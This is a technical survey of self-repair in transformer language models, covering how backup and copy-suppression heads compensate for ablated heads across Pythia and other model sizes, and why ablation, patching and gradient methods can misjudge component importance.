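Gupta and colleagues tested whether larger models compensate more. They removed a known amount of direct contribution from six Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and measured how much of it the rest of each network restored on the Mary-and-John task. More heads responded to the damage in the largest model than in the smallest, but together they restored less of the removed contribution.

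### Equal damage in six models

The six models were trained on the same text in the same order, and they do the task about equally well. Each gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on at least about 99% of prompts, and the average lead ranged from 4.0 to 5.1 logits across models.

The team removed heads from each model in order of their direct contribution and compared the models at the point where each had lost 0.5 logits, interpolating between neighbouring settings. Removing the same number of heads from each model would have been unfair, because the contribution of the ten strongest retrieval heads ranged from 1.3 logits in one model to 3.7 in another.

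At that point, Pythia-410M had restored about 0.55 logits, more than it had lost, so the correct name's lead was about 0.05 logits larger than in the undamaged model. Pythia-12B had restored only about 0.12 logits, which left 0.38 as output harm. In the simpler comparison, with ten heads removed from every model, repair also fell, from about 80% of the deficit at 410M to 29% at 12B.

In a second experiment, the team used one set of prompts to choose the heads and the intervention strength, then measured the effects on 2,000 new prompts. This time the deficit was about 0.8 logits. All values in the table are in logits, and "other heads" excludes the targeted heads and the copy-suppression heads.

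| Model | Deficit | Released suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Total repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 0.864 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | 1.021 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | 0.783 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.412 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.268 |
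| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.270 |

The three smaller models restored slightly more than they lost, while the three larger ones restored between 32% and 46% of what they lost. Most of the decline came between 1.4B and 2.8B, and the 6.9B and 12B models were almost the same.

A step like this is harder to attribute to size than a steady slope. The team tested only one trained model of each size, so its confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between repeated training runs of the same model. Pythia's design also changes at that step, from 384 heads at 1.4B to 1,024 at 2.8B.

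### Which responses shrink

Released suppression differs most between the two ends of the suite. In the 0.5-logit comparison, it offset about 73% of the deficit at 410M and just over 10% at 12B. The larger model had less suppression to release. In the undamaged models, the copy-suppression heads reduced the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits (25%) at 410M and 0.2 logits (5%) at 12B. Unless these heads start to support the right name, they can't release more than they were subtracting, so at 12B they could offset at most 40% of a 0.5-logit deficit.

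The net backup response from the other heads and the MLP layers was nearly the same in both models, at 0.16 logits for 410M and 0.14 for 12B. The other heads alone restored 0.17 of the 0.21 logits that released suppression left at 410M (80%), and 0.07 of the 0.78 it left at 12B (9%). These percentages overstate the difference in the heads' response because much more was left to restore at 12B. Released suppression therefore accounts for most of the difference in total repair between these two models.

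The conclusion changes if the comparison starts from 1B instead of 410M. The copy-suppression heads in the 1B model released nothing, so the whole decline from 1B to 12B comes from a smaller response by the other heads. Total repair is lower in all three larger models, but no single type of compensation shrinks steadily with size.

The split between released suppression and backup also depends on which heads the team counted as copy-suppression heads. The team chose two in every model by testing the weights. If a large model spreads suppression over ten heads, the release from the other eight gets counted as backup, and the figure for standing suppression is too low. Opposition to the answer may well extend beyond two heads. Ahmad and colleagues cite a finding by Oskin that, across 18 models, the total contribution opposing the predicted token was typically seven times the total supporting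 it.

However, this choice can't explain the decline in total repair. Once the team has chosen which heads to remove, total repair depends only on the deficit and the output harm. Moving a head from one group to the other shifts repair between the two terms without changing their sum.

Another experiment suggests that backup heads and copy-suppression heads respond to different triggers. The team removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads, while every other component still received it. The backup heads' contributions barely changed or fell slightly, although they rose when the retrieval heads were missing altogether. Copy-suppression heads, however, suppressed less when they lost only this direct input. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to changes elsewhere in the network, so the strength of their response could change with model size even if the retrieval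 heads stayed the same.

### More heads, but a similar share of them

The evidence that compensation grows with model size comes from counting heads. Pythia-410M has 98 retrieval heads and Pythia-12B has 389. The backup response is also spread across more heads in the larger model. One head was enough to supply 90% of the positive attention responses in the 1B model, while the 12B model needed at least 34.

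Larger models also have more heads in total, which is the number of layers multiplied by the number of heads in each.

| Model | All heads | Retrieval heads | Share | Heads supplying 90% of the positive response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 384 | 98 | 26% | 9 | 2.3% |
| 1B | 128 | 27 | 21% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 1.4B | 384 | 105 | 27% | 14 | 3.6% |
| 2.8B | 1,024 | 283 | 28% | 19 | 1.9% |
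| 6.9B | 1,024 | 266 | 26% | 32 | 3.1% |
| 12B | 1,440 | 389 | 27% | 34 | 2.4% |

The share of retrieval heads hardly changes, and the share of heads supplying most of the response is almost the same at 12B as at 410M. The 1B model also looks less odd, since it has fewer, larger heads than the 410M model. More heads take part in the larger models, but the number grows roughly in proportion to the total number of heads.

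The criterion for retrieval heads is also loose. On each prompt, a head scored half a point if it attended from the end of the prompt to the right name and the model predicted that name, and another half if it attended from the second "John" to the first. Heads averaging at least 0.1 qualified, so a head that only detects the repeated name and copies nothing into the output could count as a retrieval head. The number of backup heads doesn't measure their strength, because 34 heads can supply 90% of a small response.

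### Protection and breakage

Total repair is the effect of protective responses minus what Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. If protective responses restore 0.6 logits and breakage removes 0.3, total repair is 0.3 logits, the same as in a model where protective responses restore 0.3 and nothing breaks. A decline in total repair could therefore mean that protection is weaker, that more breaks, or both.

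Gupta and colleagues separated these possibilities by preventing the protective heads from compensating. They removed the retrieval heads as before, but fixed selected backup heads at their outputs from the undamaged run. They then repeated the test with the copy-suppression heads fixed too. The last column estimates how much harm the two groups' responses prevent, calculated as the harm with both groups fixed minus the harm when they were free to respond.

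| Model | Deficit | Harm with free responses | Harm with backups fixed | Harm with both fixed | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 | 0.80 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 | 1.04 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 | 0.49 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 | 1.29 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 | 0.34 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 | 0.44 |

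The 2.8B model had the largest saving, although its total repair was less than half of its deficit. With both groups held fixed, its harm exceeded the deficit by 0.88 logits, so the rest of the network had made the damage much worse. The harm also exceeded the deficit at 6.9B and 12B, by 0.08 and 0.17 logits. In these three models, the added damage offsets some of the protection, so total repair understates it.

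Protection looks weaker in the two largest models, which had the smallest savings. Between 410M and 12B, however, the saving fell by 45%, less than the 69% fall in total repair. Whether protection generally declines with size depends heavily on how much weight the 2.8B model is given. The average saving is 0.78 logits in the three smaller models and 0.69 in the three larger ones, but the larger group's average drops to 0.39 without 2.8B.

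At 12B, holding the backups fixed added 0.30 logits of harm, even though the net response of all the other heads was only 0.07. The team suggests, but did not test, that some of the other heads oppose the backups, and that this cancellation might increase when the response is spread over more heads. The 0.30 also includes effects on later components, which read the backups' output.

The 1B model shows how one type of compensation can replace another. A single head supplied at least 90% of its positive attention response, and the net response of the other heads was 1.11 logits. Holding that one head fixed added only 0.10 logits of harm, although these figures suggested it might add about 1. Holding the copy-suppression heads fixed too added another 0.94. Perhaps the backup head normally restores the prediction of "Mary", which keeps the copy-suppression heads suppressing it. They would then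 suppress it less only when the backup head can't respond. If so, suppression could have been available for release at 1B even though the earlier table shows none released.

These savings are rough estimates. The team selected backup heads because their responses had helped, so the test was likely to find protection. The test also let the MLP layers and remaining heads change. At 1.4B, holding the backup heads fixed slightly reduced the deficit, to 0.71 logits, so the saving may be about 0.05 too low.

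### The overshoot hypothesis

To investigate why a larger model would have less suppression to release, Gupta and colleagues examined how the prediction forms. They applied the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

In the four smaller models, the correct name's average lead rose above its final value in a middle or late layer and then fell, which the team calls an overshoot. At 6.9B and 12B, the lead was largest at the output. The hypothesis is that small models promote "Mary" too strongly and then correct the excess with copy suppression, while large models build the answer more accurately and need less correction. If so, removing retrieval heads from a small model would also remove the need for correction, and the resulting drop in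 copy suppression would offset much of the loss.

If this is right, one kind of repair weakens as models get better at forming the answer, so its decline would not mean that large models have lost a safety margin.

The team tested whether overshoot and suppression develop together by examining ten training checkpoints each for the 410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models. Suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot. The two grew, levelled off or declined together, and in some cases both stayed weak. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but some third change during training could also cause it. Changing either overshoot or suppression during training would be a stronger test. The analysis includes only one of the two large models with no overshoot, 6.9B, because the team could not confirm where the 12B checkpoints came from.

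*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives some independent evidence that models become sensitive to repetition before they develop suppression. It studied an early stage of training at which models do worse than chance because the repeated name has the higher logit. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the second occurrence of the repeated name with a different name raised the logit difference by 0.46 at that stage but lowered it by 4.08 at the end of training. In two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, the head that later became the main suppressor had almost no effect at the early stage. Replacing the suppressing heads in the mature GPT-2 models lowered the logit difference by 1.5 to 1.9, so suppression helped the right answer there. These results fit the idea that suppression develops to correct earlier copying, but they don't show that suppression corrects too strong a preference for the right name.

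The overshoot also depends on how one measures the prediction. When Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of the rest of the vocabulary, instead of with the other name, the average score peaked at the final layer in all six models. Late layers in the smaller models therefore narrow the gap between the two names while the right name's average lead over the rest of the vocabulary keeps growing. Copy suppression can't explain all of the apparent fall, because part of it comes from the logit lens using a different normalisation scale at each layer.

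### OPT, quantisation and pruning

The team repeated the comparison at 0.5 logits on four of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, to check whether the trend extends beyond Pythia. The share of the deficit left after released suppression again increased with size. At 6.7B, it slightly exceeded the whole deficit because the copy-suppression heads subtracted more after the damage than before. These results support the finding about suppression but don't compare total repair. In separate tests that did not equalise the damage, OPT-6.7B still showed substantial repair.

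The quantisation test gives a more complete comparison. The team again rounded the weights of retrieval heads to 4 bits, but with a less crude scheme, and divided the output harm by the deficit. This fraction rose from 0.55 at 410M to 0.91 at 12B in Pythia, and from 0.41 at 125M to 0.98 at 6.7B in OPT. It did not change smoothly across the intermediate Pythia models, two of which never reached the intended deficit of 0.5 logits.

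Pythia-410M restored about 45% of the deficit from quantisation, but about 110% of a nominally equal deficit from removing heads. The amount of repair measured at one model size therefore depends on the kind of damage as well as the model.

For the pruning test, the team removed half of the heads in each Pythia model but never the copy-suppression heads. From up to 200,000 random selections, they picked three "unlucky" ones that removed the most top-ten retrieval heads. With these three, average repair stayed positive but declined as model size increased. With ordinary random selections, repair varied around zero and showed no steady trend.

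The pruning results are hard to compare with the others because removing half of the heads also removes many potential backups and heads that supply inputs for earlier steps. Repair near zero could therefore mean that there was little compensation, or that damage from the pruning cancelled it out. Sparing the copy-suppression heads also preserves a form of repair that ordinary compression might destroy.

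### Interchangeable circuits

Other studies examine redundancy without measuring repair. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has only one circuit for a task. They used five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters, and a copying task in which the model reads A B C D, then later A B C, and has to produce D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and ran an automated search that removes connections with little effect on the output. Three searches per model in each of five conditions gave 75 circuits.

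The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated searches under the same condition, but they worked almost equally well on one another's inputs. In every model above 70M parameters, the connections shared by circuits from most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped activations between conditions and found them interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference.

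This shows that models of several sizes contain more than one adequate set of connections for the same computation. Makou and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to redundant or compensating pathways, since the search can drop any one and keep another. But the main result, that circuits are interchangeable at each size, doesn't establish whether the number of alternatives grows with size, and three searches per condition would be too few to count them.

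In the study, circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger than those for common tokens, even though the model and the task were the same. This is another reason not to assume that a larger circuit is more redundant.

### Removing heads and layers

A more common way to compare redundancy is to remove heads and measure how much performance drops. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) did this for heads that help Pythia models interpret ambiguous words, measuring performance against human judgements of how related the meanings are. Removing heads reduced the fit to these judgements about 30 times as much in the 14M model as in the 410M model. The study suggests that heads in the larger model may have overlapping functions.

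Part of that difference can be explained without overlap between heads. The 410M model has 16 times as many heads, so if the work were spread evenly, each head would matter a sixteenth as much even without backups. The remaining factor of roughly two could come from compensation, more parallel contributors or the choice of heads.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the Mary-and-John study) groups the heads of GPT-2 small by how well the directions they write to match those that later heads read from. One group of 30 contained all five heads that standard tests identify as induction heads. Ablating those five removed 60.8% of the model's ability to copy a repeated random sequence, while ablating all 30 removed 94.7%. Random sets of the same size, taken from the same layers, removed about 2%.

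The other 25 heads had little effect individually, so they provide some kind of redundancy. They might be backups, parallel contributors or heads that supply the induction heads with input. Wang reports that removing the corresponding group also disrupts copying in larger models, up to Pythia-2.8B. In those models the group can contain more than half of a layer's heads, which makes it harder to choose a comparable random set.

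Wang also removed two directions from the residual stream at every layer, rather than heads. This eliminated 82 to 96% of the copying ability in six models. The larger models lost only slightly less, with a loss of 96% in Pythia-160M and 90% in Pythia-6.9B. Having more heads offers little protection when they all depend on the same directions. But the intervention wasn't specific to copying, as it also severely worsened Pythia-6.9B's predictions on ordinary text.

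*Conditional Co-Ablation* extended its search for backups to eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In all eight, the induction heads it identified as backups completed the copying circuit better than random heads. In five of the eight, they also did better than the model's next strongest induction heads. This suggests that backups are common across model families, but the study did not test for a trend with size.

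Outside language models, *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed heads from the image encoders of CLIP, a system that matches pictures with text. It removed 31% of the heads in the smallest encoder, 34% in the next, and 40% in the largest. The method looked for heads that harmed the image representation, not redundant ones, so this trend doesn't show that larger models are more redundant, although people who make that claim sometimes have results like this in mind.

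Removing several layers together can reveal redundancy that single removals miss. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed layers from GPT-2 medium and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing layers 5, 13 and 15 individually raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. Removing all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17% expected from adding the individual increases or the roughly 18% expected from compounding them.

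One explanation is that each layer partly compensates for the loss of the others. *No Free Swap* offers another, that each removal disturbs the input to later layers and makes the next removal more damaging. Both explanations would produce the same perplexities, and the experiment covers only one model size.

### Above 12 billion parameters

No published study appears to have measured this kind of repair in a language model larger than Pythia-12B. McGrath and colleagues used a 7B model, Rushing and Nanda's tests included Llama-7B, and Ahmad and colleagues' main experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues also found repair in Llama 3.1 8B, but did not compare it with repair in equally damaged models of other sizes.

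The closest evidence is the unexplained gap between direct and total effects in Chinchilla 70B. Self-repair could produce such a gap, but the researchers did not break the gap down by cause.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have 80 layers each. It treated a small rise in perplexity as a sign that the removed layer was redundant. That rise measures only the harm to the output, so it can't show how much later layers compensated.

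The same study also compared two ways of placing normalisation in a model. Removing early layers did more damage with the study's own placement than with the standard one, so a comparison between large and small models would need to keep the placement the same.

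## How compensation misleads ablation tests

Suppose a large model has two heads that can write "Mary". Head A adds 2 logits to Mary's lead. Head B adds nothing while A works, but adds 1.8 logits when A is removed. A smaller model has head A but no head B.

| Heads removed | Loss in the small model | Loss in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | (no such head) | 0 |
| A and B | (no such head) | 2 |

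Head A contributes the same 2 logits in both undamaged models, and the large model differs only in having a backup. But a researcher who removes one head at a time will find that A is essential in the small model and barely matters in the large one, and that B doesn't matter at all. These results could wrongly suggest that the large model lacks the small model's mechanism and gets the answer some other way.

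The error can also go in the opposite direction. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.80 logits of direct contribution from Pythia-410M, the output got slightly better, while removing 0.85 from Pythia-12B made it 0.58 logits worse. Judging by the outputs alone, only the larger model would seem to use these heads.

Ablation can mislead in at least five ways:

- A primary head looks minor because other components make up for its loss.
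- A backup looks irrelevant because it does little while the primary head works.
- A circuit that leaves out the backups still reproduces the intact model's behaviour, so it passes a faithfulness test.
- Removing the same number of heads from two models removes different amounts of contribution.
- The verdict on a component changes with the values that replace its output.

### Overdetermination and preemption

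Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which a head matters if the output would have been different without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this idea to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, and argues that it misses causes when several would each have been enough to produce the effect. Lewis accepted that something can be a cause even if the effect would have happened without it.

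If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, the breaking is overdetermined. The bottle would have broken with only one of the rocks, so neither passes the test. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) also describes overdetermining causes in the usual sense, as contributing to an effect without being necessary for it. Parallel heads can behave like this if the researcher only counts right answers, but the logit difference, a finer measure, still shows what each head contributes.

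A finer measure doesn't help with heads A and B, which are a case of preemption. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it instead. Her throw therefore made no difference to whether the bottle broke, even though her rock broke it.

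Her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. The team did something similar in GPT-2 small. When all the other components could respond, the backup name movers scored 0.74 when disturbed and the primary ones only 0.14. The team then held various sets of later components at their undamaged values and averaged the results, which raised the primaries' score to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60. The ordinary test had therefore ranked the two groups in the wrong order. The documented backups are also easier to see than the invented head B, since several already promote "Mary" in the intact model.

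Mueller's second objection is that counterfactual dependence isn't always transitive. If a hiker survives a rolling boulder by ducking, the survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Self-repair has the same structure, with the damage as the boulder and the later heads' response as the ducking.

A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can therefore miss how an intermediate step works. An earlier study of Pythia-70M found an internal signal that promotes the next item in a numbered list, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller measured effects on that signal instead of on the output, and found signals earlier in the model for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

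### What a patching score contains

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out why single-head tests give such different answers. They compared two versions of the test. In noising, the researcher runs the normal prompt, replaces one head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, and measures the loss. In denoising, the researcher runs the prompt with unrelated names, inserts the head's output from the normal prompt, and measures the gain. The two results differ by an interaction term, which reflects how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing:

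$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}.$$

Noising head A in the large model has an effect of 0.2. If B is inactive in the prompt with unrelated names because it has nothing to copy, denoising A has the full effect of 2. The interaction is then −1.8, which is the repair by B with its sign reversed.

Name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small follows this pattern. It had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.575 logits, but its noising effect was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. The interaction was −2.281.

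Denoising can also miss important heads. Noising ranked all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads among the 26 most important heads, but denoising ranked only one of them that high. These heads help detect a repeated name. Restoring one of them in a prompt without a repeated name does little, because the other heads it works with still have no repeated name to detect.

When researchers remove several heads together, the loss includes each head's individual effect plus an interaction term for each combination of the removed heads. In the two-head example, the joint loss of 2 is 0.2 from A, 0 from B and 1.8 from the pair. Single-head tests cannot reveal the 1.8. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million combinations, far too many to test one by one.

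A negative interaction doesn't show which heads back each other up. All four documented backups that resemble name movers have a negative interaction, but three of them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect after Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers as before. Head 10.2 has an interaction close to zero, yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from lowering Mary's lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

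Even this test may understate the response, because it measures total effects. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 could write more than before and still show no change, if other components make up for their loss in turn. (Head 9.0 can't write more, since no name mover comes before it.)

Self-repair can also occur with no interaction between A and the rest of the model. Suppose that B adds 0.9 logits for every logit by which A falls below its usual output on a prompt, and subtracts 0.9 for every logit above it. A's usual output on the prompt with unrelated names is zero, so inserting A's 2 logits there makes B subtract 1.8. Noising and denoising both give 0.2, and the interaction is zero, even though B makes up for nine tenths of A's loss. Agreement between noising and denoising is therefore not evidence that nothing compensates. This matters in practice because Ahmad and colleagues measured nearly linear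 responses.

### Why gradient methods share the problem

Patching takes a separate run for each component, so researchers often use gradients to estimate its effects in large models. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a component's activation changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every component. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the change in activation that patching would make.

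The gradient includes the responses of later components. If B makes up 0.9 of every logit that A loses, Mary's lead changes by only 0.1 for each logit of change in A. The estimated loss from removing A is then 0.2, the same misleading figure that ablation gives. If B stays off until A has lost half of its output, a small change in A triggers no response, and the estimate is 2, which happens to equal A's direct effect. The gradient doesn't reveal B in either case, because B writes nothing in the intact model and so the estimated effect of removing it is zero.

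Compensation also makes the estimate sensitive to small errors in the gradient. The true effect of removing A is a direct loss of 2 minus an indirect gain of 1.8, or 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the gain by 10%, the estimated loss is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found this problem in Pythia-12B, in *AtP*, on a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in. Among the neurons that attribution patching underestimated most seriously and their correction recovered, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with 10 times for head A. A third had no direct effect, so it needs another explanation, perhaps two indirect effects that cancel.

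Their correction repeats the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to depend on the prompt. The correction is also designed to match ordinary patching, which, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge, gives little weight to a component if later ones make up for its loss, so even a perfect estimate would give head A a score of 0.2.

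*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compares gradients with ablation in four-layer transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye ranked each model's heads and MLP layers by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated, and again by the size of the gradients on their weights, a cruder measure than attribution patching. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, and in one of the ten sorting models it was −0.18.

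Ye calls components "gradient bloats" if they rank much higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting models, removing one bloat lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye treats this as a failure of the gradient, which doesn't distinguish individually redundant components from critical ones. I think it is at least as much a failure of single ablation. The gradient ranked these components highly, and they turned out to be important together, but removing them one at a time made them look dispensable.

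The gradient clearly underestimated the importance of some components. On the reversing task, removing the two it underestimated most lowered accuracy by 36.4 points. Compensation may not be the reason, since gradients in these models were generally larger in early layers, regardless of a component's importance.

Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure is the joint damage divided by the average loss from removing one bloat. Independent losses would add up, so removing two bloats should lower accuracy by 6.2 points and removing five should lower it by 15.5. The results also varied a lot between models. In one, removing a single bloat lowered accuracy by 9 points and removing them together lowered it by 14, less than two independent losses would. In another, single removals slightly improved accuracy, while the joint removal took it from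 73% to zero. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right, so parallel contributors could produce such a drop without any component responding to the damage.

### Circuits that pass, and scores that move

*Slaying the Hydra* points out that faithfulness tests show what a circuit can do alone, but not how much the intact model depends on it, because other components may compensate when the circuit is missing. This is why Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit for the Mary-and-John task could pass a faithfulness test without including any backups.

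Removing the circuit instead gives results that are just as hard to interpret. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 26 heads in the GPT-2 small circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing the outputs of the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs had already been replaced. On balance, these heads favor the right name when the circuit is intact and the wrong one when it is missing, which is the opposite of what a backup does. (The documented backups are among the 26.) A large loss from removing a circuit may therefore include harm done by the heads that remain.

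Faithfulness scores also depend heavily on how the researcher computes them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the 26-head circuit, whose original score of 87% came from replacing whole heads with average outputs at the token positions the circuit specifies.

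Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the median score to well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections. Replacing whole heads with outputs from single prompts lowered the score, and so did ablating every token position. The score rose with the number of prompts in the average and was higher for one order of the two names than the other.

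A circuit's score also depends on whether averaging across prompts comes before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. On real prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few extreme scores reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while failing to match it on many individual prompts.

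Some of these disagreements have no right answer. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny model compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections matters only because it carries each character's position. The connection looks unnecessary when its signal is replaced with one from another prompt, because the positions are the same, but essential when the signal is replaced with zeros, which erases the positions. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether computing positions is part of the task.

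Three automated search methods had seemed to miss part of this model's circuit, but they recovered it perfectly when the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the searches. So if researchers use one kind of ablation to find the circuit in a small model and another kind in a large model, a difference between the two circuits need not mean that the mechanism changed.

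### The same procedure, different damage

Using the same procedure on both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The ten strongest retrieval heads contribute 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and 3.7 in another. If every Pythia model restored exactly half of any loss, removing these heads would cause a net loss of 0.65 logits in the first model and 1.85 in the second. The second would look almost three times as dependent on these heads, and might seem to have less backup, even though both restored the same share.

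Counting right answers can greatly understate how much an ablation removed. In GPT-2 XL, the largest sets of heads that Gupta and colleagues removed had contributed more than the correct name's entire logit lead, yet that name still had the higher logit on average after the removal.

Each kind of ablation disrupts the model by a different amount, and the choice of replacement prompt also changes which heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the replacement prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, though, and noising with it left all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranked second when the names were unrelated.

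The results of noising and denoising differed more in some larger models. With unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and on a task that involves choosing a later year it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. This might mean that heads interact more in larger models. But larger models also have many more heads, and if most of them barely affect the task, small errors could change their ranks and lower the correlation. Either way, the choice of method can matter more in a large model than in a small one.

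### When a weak effect is just a weak effect

If researchers could blame every weak ablation result on unseen backups, no ablation could count against a proposed mechanism. When Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that a second rock would have broken anyway, her throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks, but neither does a bystander who throws nothing. A dormant backup can likewise look the same as an irrelevant head in the intact model, so researchers can also mistake an irrelevant head for a backup.

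A plausible role doesn't show that a component contributes to the intact model's output. Some of the components that Ahmad and colleagues selected for their effect on words such as "true" and "false" had no influence on the verdict in the intact models, and others opposed it. Compensation also isn't always the norm. On the Barcelona prompt, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect, so most of them had a larger effect when later components could respond.

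A large direct effect can also mislead, because the rest of the model may cancel it in normal operation. Suppose that head A adds 2 logits and a later MLP layer subtracts 1.8 whenever A is active. Removing A also stops the subtraction, so Mary's lead falls by only 0.2, as it did with the backup. The formula for self-repair gives 1.8 in both cases, but here A only improved the output by 0.2 in the first place, so the ablation measures its importance correctly. The two cases can be distinguished by deleting the other component and keeping A, since deleting the backup changes nothing while deleting the MLP layer raises Mary's lead by 1.8.

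This matters for whether a mechanism persists in a larger model. The large model still uses A as much as the small one does if a backup explains the weak effect, but it gets much less from the head if an MLP layer cancels most of A's output. For a related reason, Kramár and colleagues question whether researchers should worry about finding every component with a large direct effect. Direct effects are easy to calculate for the whole model, but they miss components that contribute only through others, including everything that acts before the final position.

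### What it takes to claim self-repair

To claim that something offset the loss from an ablation, a researcher needs at least a measured gap between the direct contribution lost and the fall in the output. The offset could still be due to rescaling or weaker opposition from other components.

To claim that backup heads compensated for an ablation, one also has to identify those heads and show that their response protected the output. The GPT-2 small experiment did this by holding the backup heads' outputs at their values from the undamaged model.

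Any serious damage might make other heads look more important, so the response should also be specific to the heads that are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* checked this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers lowered the score for picking out the documented backups from about 0.94 to an average of 0.40, slightly below chance, so the backups' response depended on which heads were removed.

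A larger loss from removing components together than the sum of the losses from removing each alone is useful supporting evidence for compensation, but components that contribute in parallel can also produce this result if the measure is accuracy. The joint removal might also have damaged something the model needs for many tasks, so *Slaying the Hydra* tests the same removal on the model's other tasks and subtracts the average damage there.

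Tests for compensation need a different starting point when the ablated head acts early in the circuit. An S-inhibition head works mainly by steering the name movers' attention, so its direct effect on the logits is a poor measure of how much the model relies on it. A claim that the model compensated for losing the head should start from how much the name movers' attention changed, and then show that something restored that attention or made up for the change's effect on the answer.

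## Measuring a mechanism that has backups

Head A contributes 2 logits, but removing it alone lowers the total by only 0.2 because its backup, head B, makes up the rest. To see what A contributes, a researcher can remove both heads, stop B from responding, or look for heads whose importance grows once A is gone.

The researcher can also avoid ablation altogether. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed factual recall through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model using information flow routes, a method that traces contributions backwards from the predicted token and keeps those above a threshold. Because this method removes no components, it doesn't trigger compensation. It would find A but miss B, which contributes nothing in the intact model.

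### Removing heads together

In joint ablation, the researcher lists the suspected primary heads and the suspected backups, then removes each group alone and both together. If removing both reduces performance by more than the two separate removals combined, the effect of one group depends on whether the other is present.

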